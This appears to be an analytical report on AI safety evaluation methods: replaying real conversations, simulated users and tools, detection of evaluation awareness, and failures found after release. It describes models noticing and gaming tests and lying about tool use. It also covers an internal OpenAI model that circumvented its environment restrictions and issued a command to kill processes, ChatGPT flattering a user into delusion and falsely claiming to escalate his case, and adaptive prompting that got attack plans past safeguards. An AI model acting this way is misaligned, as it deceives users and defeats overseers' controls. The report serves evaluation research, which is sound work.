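Apart from the mental-health tests, these studies mostly measure realism, task success or user ratings, not harm. The simulators' habits probably carry over to safety tests, because those tests use the same kinds of model to play users. We can only infer how much those habits change the rate of unsafe replies and, in some cases, whether they raise or lower it.

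Simulated users can hide a chatbot's failures to recognise danger if they describe their problems more clearly than real users do. Suppose a chatbot misses 5% of warning signs that users state plainly and 40% of those they only hint at. If 80% of simulated users speak plainly, the test will show a miss rate of 12%. If only 20% of real users speak plainly, the true rate is 33%. Simulated users who exaggerate their distress could also make the miss rate look too low, because a user who describes his own sobbing is hard to overlook. Tests in standard, well-spelled English could also miss failures that affect speakers of other dialects.

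Tests with a cooperative simulated user miss failures that follow a disagreement. If the simulated user accepts the first refusal, the test can't show whether the chatbot would still refuse the tenth request. If it never insists that it is right, the test can't show whether the chatbot would give in. A cooperative simulated user may also let mistakes pass. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the agent found the wrong flight booking. The human customer kept objecting, while GPT-4o, playing the customer, told the agent to add three bags to it. But a simulator's constant praise could encourage a chatbot to flatter the user, and the test would then overstate the chatbot's tendency to flatter.

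If a simulated user ends the conversation early, the test misses any failures that would have started later, including gradual drift and growing dependence on the chatbot. Testers can set a minimum length, but a simulated user that has already got what it wanted may fill the remaining turns with thanks. Its brief therefore needs new facts or aims for later turns, like the checkpoints in *SAFE-Teen*.

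Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the main conclusions hold. Developers can do this with volunteers for ordinary use, but they can't responsibly ask people in a crisis to test whether a chatbot will make the crisis worse. For those cases, the best available check is to compare the simulated users with real past conversations, or to replay those conversations through the new model.

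## Replaying real conversations through a new model

Real conversations contain the impatience, spelling mistakes and vague requests that simulated users tend to lack, and replaying them keeps these features. OpenAI calls its version of this method Deployment Simulation. Williams and colleagues used it to forecast how often new models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with the rates they measured after release.

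### The five steps

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep everything up to the chosen message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment meant to match the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and fix the judge's instructions for each one. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast.
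5. After release, the same judge labels the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compare the two rates.

In the paper's notation, r(X → Y) is the rate of a behaviour when model X continues openings from model Y's conversations, and r(X) is the rate when people use X. GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, so r(5.4 → 5.2) is the forecast for GPT-5.4, and r(5.4) is the rate to compare it with.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 forecasts covered 20 categories. Eleven were for content such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the others were for misaligned actions, such as the model claiming to have finished work it hadn't done.

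The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled only the last reply in each conversation. Because its labels were used for both the forecasts and the later rates, agreement between the two doesn't show that the judge is accurate. If it misses a kind of failure in both sets, the forecast will still look accurate.

### Forecasts that matched later use

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared replay's forecasts with those from Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and that OpenAI already used in its launch decisions. The set covers nine content categories, which gives 27 changes over three releases. In 13 of them, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay forecast the right direction for 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts for 7.

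Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts were ties. Its prompts on extremism drew no unsafe replies from any of the models, so it forecast no change, and the researchers counted this as wrong each time. Excluding extremism, replay was right on 9 of 10 changes and Challenging Prompts on 7. The ties still point to a weakness, because prompts that every model passes can't detect a change that occurs in real use.

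Developers learn only after release which rates have changed by a factor of 1.5. Replay was right on 8 of the 14 smaller changes and Challenging Prompts on 9, which is little better than guessing.

The forecast rates were usually close to the actual rates. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

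This correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are far more common than others. With GPT-5.4, the rates ranged from about 2 to over 300 per 100,000 replies, so any forecast that separates common behaviours from rare ones will correlate well with the outcome. For this release, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

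### Forecasts that missed

Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that replay would be more accurate than the previous model's rates, but the results didn't support it. Replay scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally accurate, a result at least this favourable to replay would occur by chance about two-thirds of the time.

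The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

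The average score depends mostly on the common behaviours, so a large error on a rare but severe harm would hardly affect it. Replay did far better than the old rate on lying about tools and far worse on fabricated facts, and these two results almost cancelled out.

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had done a search. Replay forecast that this would become much rarer than in GPT-5.2, but it became three times as common, at 21 times the forecast rate. Overall, the forecasts were too low for 12 behaviours and too high for 7. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

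Replay had an advantage where behaviour changed most. It was more accurate than reusing the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Reusing old rates will always miss a sudden change, so replay can still be worth running even if its average accuracy is no better.

The history of the registered forecasts weakens the evidence further. The researchers filed their first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. Those forecasts did not beat the old rates (p = 0.64) or Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13) at the 5% significance level. After the release, the researchers made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, before any of them had looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts clearly beat Challenging Prompts (p = 0.006).

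The researchers then found two errors in the data for the rival methods. Correcting them raised that p-value to 0.047 and the p-value for the comparison with old rates from 0.20 to 0.66. Because they made these corrections after seeing the outcomes, they say the final result against Challenging Prompts isn't confirmatory. They published all three sets of results. The only forecasts made before the release didn't show an advantage over either alternative.

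### Errors from the environment and from the openings

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the live product, or because people's conversations with the new model differ from those with the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also having GPT-5.4 continue openings from its own real conversations:

- The environment error is the factor between r(5.4 → 5.4) and r(5.4). The model and the source of the openings are the same, so only the environment differs.
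- The opening error is the factor between r(5.4 → 5.2) and r(5.4 → 5.4). The model and the environment are the same, so only the openings differ.
- The full error is the factor between r(5.4 → 5.2) and r(5.4).

Suppose a behaviour occurs 30 times per 100,000 replies in real use. In simulation, GPT-5.4 shows it 10 times per 100,000 replies when it continues its own openings and 15 times when it continues GPT-5.2's. The simulated environment cuts the rate to a third of its real value, and GPT-5.2's openings then raise it by half, so the full error is a factor of two. Because the two errors partly cancel, a developer who saw only the full error would think the simulation was more accurate than it is.

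The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product's. They have since fixed this, but the study includes no later ChatGPT release to confirm the improvement.

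The age of the conversations may also matter. In a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI's changes to its system messages during those weeks could explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues sampled openings from a long period and now think the most recent conversations might give better forecasts.

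### Whether the model notices the test

Real openings also contain fewer signs of a test. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, using replies written by GPT-5.2:

- **Detection when asked.** A separate copy of GPT-5.2 reads the transcript and classifies it as real use or a test.
- **Stated awareness.** A monitor reads the reasoning that the model writes before it replies, and flags explicit statements that someone is testing its alignment.
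- **Metagaming.** Another monitor flags any reasoning about oversight, such as what an evaluator might like to see.

| Source of the conversations | Detection when asked | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
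| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

On every measure, replay was within a factor of 2.6 of real use. The detector classified 99% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests. It relied largely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

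In the SWE-Bench results, GPT-5.2 never wrote that it was in an alignment test, but it recognised every transcript as a test when asked. Stated awareness is therefore a poor measure by itself, because a model can have the information it needs to recognise a test without mentioning it.

The gap between 5% and 99% probably exaggerates the advantage of replay over OpenAI's existing tests. The comparison left out Challenging Prompts, which also come from real conversations, and OpenAI says many of its traditional evaluations come from real use and don't have this problem. GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own past conversations, whereas in a forecast the new model continues conversations that contain another model's replies. The unfamiliar style of those replies could be a clue that something is artificial, which the experiment didn't test.

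Test awareness can make a model look less safe as well as safer. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations in real coding sessions. All six did 10 to 37 percentage points worse in the test. The models stated that they were in a test in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 24% of real sessions.

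The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed they were being tested. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the warning as part of an attack. The real and test situations were only roughly matched. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also reports that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so the test could still rank models even though its absolute rates were wrong.

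Models' ability to detect tests is likely to become a bigger problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic warns in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Researchers therefore need to check whether the close match that Williams and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2 holds for each new generation.

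### What replay can show about delayed failures

Replay can find some delayed failures. The researchers sample individual user messages rather than whole conversations, so a conversation with 40 user messages is 40 times as likely to supply an opening as one with a single message. The test therefore includes late points in conversations about as often as users reach them. If a user hinted at suicide thirty messages ago and the new model overlooks the hint, replay can catch the failure because the hint is in the context no matter which model wrote the earlier replies.

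Replay is much weaker at finding failures that develop over several of the model's own replies, because the new model writes only one reply, so its concessions cannot accumulate. This limit is inferred from the design rather than measured, although Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss how a user and a model adapt to each other.

Suppose a user repeats a harmful request ten times. The old model refuses every time, but the new one would give in at the third request and add more detail with each later one. If researchers cut the conversation at the third request, they will see the first concession. If they cut it at the tenth, the context will contain nine refusals from the old model, which may lead the new model to refuse too. No cut shows how far the new model would have gone after giving in.

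The bias can also make the new model look less safe than it is. If the old model complied early, the new one has to continue a conversation that it might have stopped at the start.

The old model also influenced how long people stayed. If someone left after a refusal, there are no later messages to replay, even though they might have kept talking to a more compliant model.

The split between environment and openings gives some evidence of how much it matters whose replies are in the context. GPT-5.4 continued both its own conversations and GPT-5.2's, and its rates of misbehaviour in the two cases never differed by more than a factor of about 2.5. A model's own history therefore doesn't seem to change its overall rate of misbehaviour drastically.

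But that comparison averages over messages at every point in a conversation, and Williams and colleagues don't break their results down by conversation length. Suppose 2% of the sampled messages come after the model's 20th reply, and its own earlier replies make it ten times as likely to fail there. Its overall failure rate would rise by only 18%, which is smaller than the typical forecast error, so the increase could go unnoticed.

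In preliminary experiments, the researchers also simulated several turns and found that this didn't meaningfully improve their estimates. This counts against the worry that replay misses a lot by stopping after one reply, but they don't say how many turns they simulated, who wrote the user's messages or which behaviours they measured. If late failures contribute little to the overall rate, simulating more turns would barely change the estimate even if it revealed many more of them. Errors from the environment could also have hidden an improvement, or a cooperative simulated user might have prevented the failures. OpenAI says that simulating more turns may be an important way to improve the method.

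Two of the 20 categories seem especially likely to develop over a long exchange. Emotional reliance covers replies that encourage harmful dependence on the model, and mental health covers replies that reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. Both forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low. The forecast for emotional reliance was 10.6 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 32.1, while for mental health the forecast was 3.1 and the observed rate was 5.2. Replay would produce forecasts that are too low if it missed failures that build up over many turns, but that isn't the only possible explanation. Forecasts for harassment and extremism were also too low, and differences in the conversation openings can't explain all of the threefold gap in emotional reliance.

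OpenAI could test the inference with the kind of data it already has by comparing r(5.4 → 5.2) with r(5.4 → 5.4) separately for openings of, say, 5, 20 and 50 messages. If the gap between the two rates grew with the length of the opening, the model's own history would be a likely cause, though people may also have different kinds of long conversations with different models.

### Rare failures and missing conversations

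OpenAI's stated limit for measuring a behaviour is one in 200,000 messages. That is low for a test, but a failure at that rate would occur 5,000 times if people sent a popular product a billion messages. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing openings that are more likely to lead to a failure, then correcting the estimate for that choice, much as importance sampling does for a model's replies. This wouldn't help if the failure depends on a new ability that no old conversation called for.

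The researchers set a separate threshold for kinds of misalignment that nobody had listed. They predicted that the audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations would find none with a true rate of 0.003% or more. At that rate, a behaviour would appear about 20 times on average in 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They assumed the audit would detect any behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and it found nothing new. The rule of three would give a much tighter upper bound of about 0.0004%, but only if the audit never missed a case.

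The evidence that the audit is sensitive enough comes from one behaviour, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers found in retrospect that auditing replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. It was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in these releases, and it was relatively common. The result is little evidence that the audit would catch a rare failure, or one that is hard to recognise from a single reply.

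Replay also can't test conversations that the developer doesn't have or doesn't use. The ChatGPT sample left out:

- users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models;
- temporary chats;
- business accounts and OpenAI's own employees;
- conversations with attached files;
- use of the models through other companies' products and through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Some of these gaps probably matter more for delayed failures than for other kinds. An attached document can fill much of the context in a single turn. People may talk to companion apps for months, and those apps often run on models from other companies. People may choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how much the missing conversations would change the rates.

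The GPT-5.4 results also cover only days 7 to 21 after release. People may use a new model differently once they have learned what it can do.

### Simulated tools for agents

An agent's reply depends on files, websites and other systems that may have changed since the original session. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems would risk causing the harm that the test is supposed to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools when they replayed employees' Codex sessions, and gave this simulator four aids:

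- the original session, so that it could return the same result when the new model made the same request;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, on which it could run commands;
- a searchable database of past tool requests and results;
- read-only access to network services.

In a test of realism, GPT-5.4 saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. Without the aids, it mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions with these aids, it also misbehaved at rates close to those in real use.

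These results show that the simulation could fool GPT-5.4, but a more capable model may notice flaws that GPT-5.4 missed. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI acknowledges that inconsistencies in simulated tool results can reveal that the environment is artificial, even when the task comes from real use. The original session also becomes less helpful as the new model's behaviour diverges from it, so the simulator has to invent more.

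The single-reply limit is less severe for agents, because one reply can involve hundreds of tool calls. The new model's own actions accumulate during that reply, and a replay can show it working around one obstacle after another, but the simulator's mistakes can accumulate too. The evidence is also thinner for agents than for chat. Williams and colleagues published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in Codex, but no rates after release to compare them with. They used only employee sessions for which OpenAI had a complete copy of the code.

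Replay can also test a safeguard instead of a model. To test new monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of environments in which its long-running internal model had misbehaved.

### A public version

Outside researchers can't access private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to the release of their conversations in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had three newer models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The forecast rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

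*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but too rough for most decisions about a particular harm. In replayed WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator about as often as it did in real use, although the models in the original conversations never had this fault.

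The forecasts were worst for six behaviours linked to agents, such as lying about tools, with errors about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat contains few conversations involving agents. It is also a poor source of delayed failures, because about 67% of the sampled conversations had two user messages or fewer. About 3% contained only a greeting.

Despite this, replaying WildChat conversations produced almost the same ranking of models as Petri, which uses long conversations designed to elicit serious misalignment. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 check replies from 15 models by four companies for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of these models also had Petri scores, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. GPT-5.4 may have favoured OpenAI's models. Using OpenAI's o3 as the judge gave nearly the same order, but o3 could share that bias.

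Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement. Ordinary chats may reflect a general level of safety that also determines how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as complying too readily or inventing facts, that testers can find just as well in a two-message conversation. They don't know which explanation is correct. If the second is right, a model's rank on an overall multi-turn score is weak evidence about the failures that only a long conversation can produce, and testers would need to report those failures separately.

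## Failures that surfaced after testing

Some failures appear only once people are using a model, and reports of them can help show where testing went wrong. The test conversations may never have reached the situation, the model may have happened to behave well during testing, or the judge may have passed an unsafe reply. Case reports add a fourth possibility, that something flagged the failure but nobody acted on it.

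Known cases of failures that surfaced after testing can't be used to estimate how often testing misses failures, because the public usually doesn't hear about the ones developers find and fix before release. Ten known cases could remain after testing caught 10 of 20 failures, or after it caught 990 of 1,000.

Nobody has a full count of the harmful cases. Bloomberg Businessweek interviewed 18 people who had delusions after using chatbots or were dealing with an affected relative. El Financiero's *El lado oscuro de los chatbots de IA* (2026), which publishes the investigation in Spanish, calls the total impossible to quantify. It cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, which it calculates as 560,000 people. That figure covers all users who show these signs, and ChatGPT may have responded well to most of them.

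The facts are still in dispute in the cases that have reached the courts. The family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, alleges that ChatGPT led to his death and that OpenAI deliberately designed it to foster psychological dependence. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a court has coordinated several mental-health cases into one proceeding in California. The company asks people to reserve judgment, saying that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. Allegations alone can't establish what OpenAI tested or which step failed.

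### OpenAI's long-running internal model

The failures of an internal model that OpenAI described in July 2026 are better documented. The company had built the model to work alone for very long periods and was letting staff use it under monitoring. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to publish results, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its environment, whereas earlier models had given up. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already copied the method.

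The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's safety tests never put the model in this situation. A test that ends after twenty minutes can't catch a model that takes an hour to get round a restriction. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations meant for shorter tasks may miss such behaviour, but doesn't say how long its tests ran or whether any contained conflicting instructions. The failure did occur during an internal evaluation, but that evaluation measured how well the model could train a small language model. The model achieved a significant improvement, so a judge that looked only at the result would have recorded a success.

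OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures it had observed into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions better on long runs, and reports that the model then stayed aligned for longer. The reported improvement suggests that forgotten instructions caused some of the failures. But OpenAI published no figures, and it made several other changes before restoring access.

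One of those changes was a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops and can pause it. OpenAI checked the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low-severity.

This check is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI built the safeguards in response to incidents like these and doesn't say whether it kept any aside for the test. OpenAI also notes that the model may not have repeated its earlier misbehaviour in the replay, so when the safeguards raised no alarm, there may have been no failure to detect.

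The label "low severity" is debatable too. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out before taking effect. No harm resulted, but a test of the model's conduct should count the attempt.

OpenAI says it has seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it began restoring access. It doesn't give the number of sessions, so outsiders can't calculate an upper bound on the failure rate.

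### Allan Brooks's transcripts

The best-documented failure in a long conversation involved Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto. KIOS's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) recounts that he had used ChatGPT for everyday questions for a couple of years before he asked it about pi in May 2025. The conversation turned to the nature of mathematics, and ChatGPT told him that he was creating a new framework for understanding the world. When Brooks objected that he hadn't finished high school, it replied that this gave him a unique perspective. He came to believe that his mathematics could break encryption, and he contacted government authorities to warn them.

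*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours. Brooks had no history of mental illness. The conversation ended after about three weeks, when he took the claims to Google's Gemini and eventually got the reply that they were impossible.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the transcripts with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), he reports that safety classifiers OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. According to Futurism's summary of the results, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed that the user was unique.

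Adler told Nolan that OpenAI's classifiers could have detected the problem, but that their signal wasn't connected to the rest of the safety system. But it was Adler who ran the classifiers on these transcripts, months later. OpenAI hasn't said whether it was using them on live conversations in May 2025, so the public record doesn't show that the company saw a warning and ignored it.

Recognising the failure was also much easier for Adler than it would have been for OpenAI at the time, because he already knew which conversation to examine. A live monitor has to find it among all users' conversations, and when so few users are affected, even an accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms. Nobody has published how often these classifiers flag ordinary conversations, in which a chatbot may also agree with nearly everything the user says. False alarms matter less if the response is mild,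 such as Adler's suggestion of gently encouraging people to end long sessions and start new ones.

Finding the failure before release would have been even harder, because testers would have had to create the conversation first, with a simulated user who starts with a question about pi, doubts the model's flattery and still comes back for three weeks. A conversation that long would probably exceed Petri's default limit of 30 rounds.

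But a short test might have caught part of the problem. The percentages Futurism gives are averages over the whole transcript, so they don't show when the excessive agreement began. If ChatGPT was already agreeing with almost everything in the first hour, a test of ten replies with the same classifiers could have caught the excessive agreement, even though the harm took weeks to develop. If the agreement grew gradually, only a long test would have caught it. Adler has the data to tell which happened, since the classifiers label each message.

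These accounts don't cover what OpenAI tested before it released the version Brooks used, so it isn't possible to tell which step of that testing failed. The failures after release are clearer. Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team, described the psychological harm and sent excerpts. The first personal reply explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. The next was a general message about chatbots making mistakes. A third attempt was no more successful. Brooks had identified the failure himself, but as far as he could tell, his report didn't reach anyone who could act on it.

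ChatGPT had also assured Brooks that it was escalating the conversation for review by OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. Adler recommends regularly testing whether chatbots describe their own abilities honestly. Such a test would be easy to repeat at different points in a conversation because the tester knows the right answer.

OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its GPT-4o model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, but described these failures as rare.

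### What OpenAI has tested since August 2025

In August 2025, OpenAI said that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. It also said that some content got through because the classifier that should have blocked it underestimated its severity. Longer tests can reveal weakening safeguards, but they won't reveal a classifier's misses unless someone checks its labels independently.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported results for an updated GPT-5. OpenAI chose more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas, and an automated judge scored the replies. The table shows the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's guidelines.

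| Area | Previous GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related problems | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI selected these conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, so 27% is not the rate among users. The selection may also exaggerate the improvement. If testers collect conversations on which one model failed, a different model will tend to do better on them even if it is no safer overall. OpenAI doesn't say which models' failures it used to choose the conversations.

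Clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated tests did. In the first area, the automated results imply 89% fewer bad replies than with the previous GPT-5, while clinicians found 39% fewer than with GPT-4o. The two comparisons use different earlier models, and possibly different conversations. But in August OpenAI described GPT-5 as better than GPT-4o in mental-health emergencies, so the clinicians' figure should have been larger. Clinicians also agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of ratings, so neither figure is precise.

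OpenAI created a separate set of difficult cases, based on real situations, to test long conversations. It estimates that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in them. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't say how many conversations there were, how long they ran, or whether the 95% refers to replies or whole conversations. This last distinction matters because a small risk per reply adds up over a long conversation.

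In February 2026, OpenAI said it had new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. The tests it described in May also covered danger that becomes clear only across separate conversations. To help ChatGPT recognise this danger, another model writes short notes about earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can consult later. With GPT-5.5 Instant, safe replies in these tests rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI again gave no starting rates, so an increase of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

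The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. These scores cover only the notes the model wrote, so they don't measure how often it missed a warning sign and wrote no note.

OpenAI now tests for the weakness it admitted and has added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies to its standard checks before release. Outsiders can't yet tell how much of the weakness remains. Santa Clara University quotes Adler as cautioning that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

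### Four covert tests by a government watchdog

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling their developers. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that the GAO ran one test on each chatbot. Two tests involved a hypothetical attack meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two involved an attack meant to cause economic damage. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* adds that the tests triggered safeguards on all four chatbots, including refusals. The investigators still obtained information that the GAO considered usable in an attack, in under 12 hours of testing on each chatbot. The GAO released its report in November 2026 and withheld the prompts and methods.

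According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the report, the investigators first tried prepared prompts from published sources, none of which worked on any of the four chatbots. They succeeded once they wrote follow-ups based on the chatbots' answers. A developer who used only the prepared prompts would have seen all four chatbots pass. Researchers had already found this gap between fixed and adaptive attacks in experiments. Here it appeared in products sold to the public, with testers who posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI.

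The GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the results don't support comparisons between chatbots. Even if the four tests were independent attempts with the same chance of success, four successes out of four would be consistent with a success rate as low as 47%. One success per chatbot is still enough to show that the safeguards could fail.

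The extent of the chatbots' contribution is less certain. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI asked the GAO to clarify where details in the plans came from. Anthropic objected that the GAO hadn't measured what the same people could have found without a chatbot. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that some of the material contained errors, such as inaccurate maps.

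OpenAI's response illustrates that a test's result can depend heavily on whether a judge labels single replies or whole conversations. The company reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and found that three fell short of its current policy, yet the GAO got what it wanted from the conversations. Counting bad replies would also miss any harm spread across replies that were each acceptable on their own.

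OpenAI then tried the same requests on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which refused the prompts that had led to the three bad replies. Nobody outside the company has verified this. The investigators had also written their follow-ups in response to the older model, and would probably have tried something else after a refusal from the newer one.

The GAO's findings don't necessarily mean that the developers' own tests missed anything. AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* reports that Anthropic doesn't dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. The company told the GAO that it designs its safeguards assuming any single one can fail. A developer may therefore have found this kind of weakness before release and relied on other protections. Coverage of the report doesn't describe what any of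 the four companies had tested.

Some of those other protections may have worked too late. The investigators already had the information when two companies removed parts of the conversations and a third suspended their account after the test had ended. The GAO couldn't tell whether the removals were a safeguard or an error.

### Tests built from incidents

A situation that triggers a failure is often the hardest thing for testers to find, and an incident gives them one. OpenAI reports that when its long-running model improved on tests built from incidents, it also behaved more safely in use. This is some evidence that results on such tests carry over to real use, although the company gives no numbers.

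Outside researchers can also build tests from incidents, but they usually have to work from news reports. An article on the MIT Media Lab's website describes a study based on 18 publicly reported cases in which a chatbot had worsened someone's symptoms. The researchers had no access to company data, so they used language models to play users like those in the reports. Even a developer may lack the details it needs to reproduce a failure. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* reports that after the GAO's tests, Anthropic asked for more information so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards.

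Past incidents are a poor guide to new kinds of failure. Suppose a developer records 25 incidents, and 15 are each the only example of their type. By the Good–Turing estimate, the next incident has about a 60% chance of being a new type, for which no test exists yet. Developers who train a model on their incident tests also need to keep some incidents out of training. Otherwise, a better score may only show that the model has learned those cases.

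Incidents can also be used to test the tests. A planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a natural one, but a failure that surfaced in use is natural by definition. If the developer has kept the old model and the transcript, it can check each step separately:

- Give the transcript to the judge and see whether it flags the failure.
- Have the old model answer the critical message many times in its original context, to see how often it fails.
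- Run the original tests on the old model again, to see whether any conversation reaches a similar situation.

Williams and colleagues ran a similar check in retrospect, testing whether auditing replayed conversations would have revealed calculator hacking. For the Brooks conversation, Adler has in effect done the first check, and the classifiers flagged the replies. Nobody has published the third check, which would show whether an automated tester could have moved the conversation from a question about pi to a delusion without knowing to look for one.
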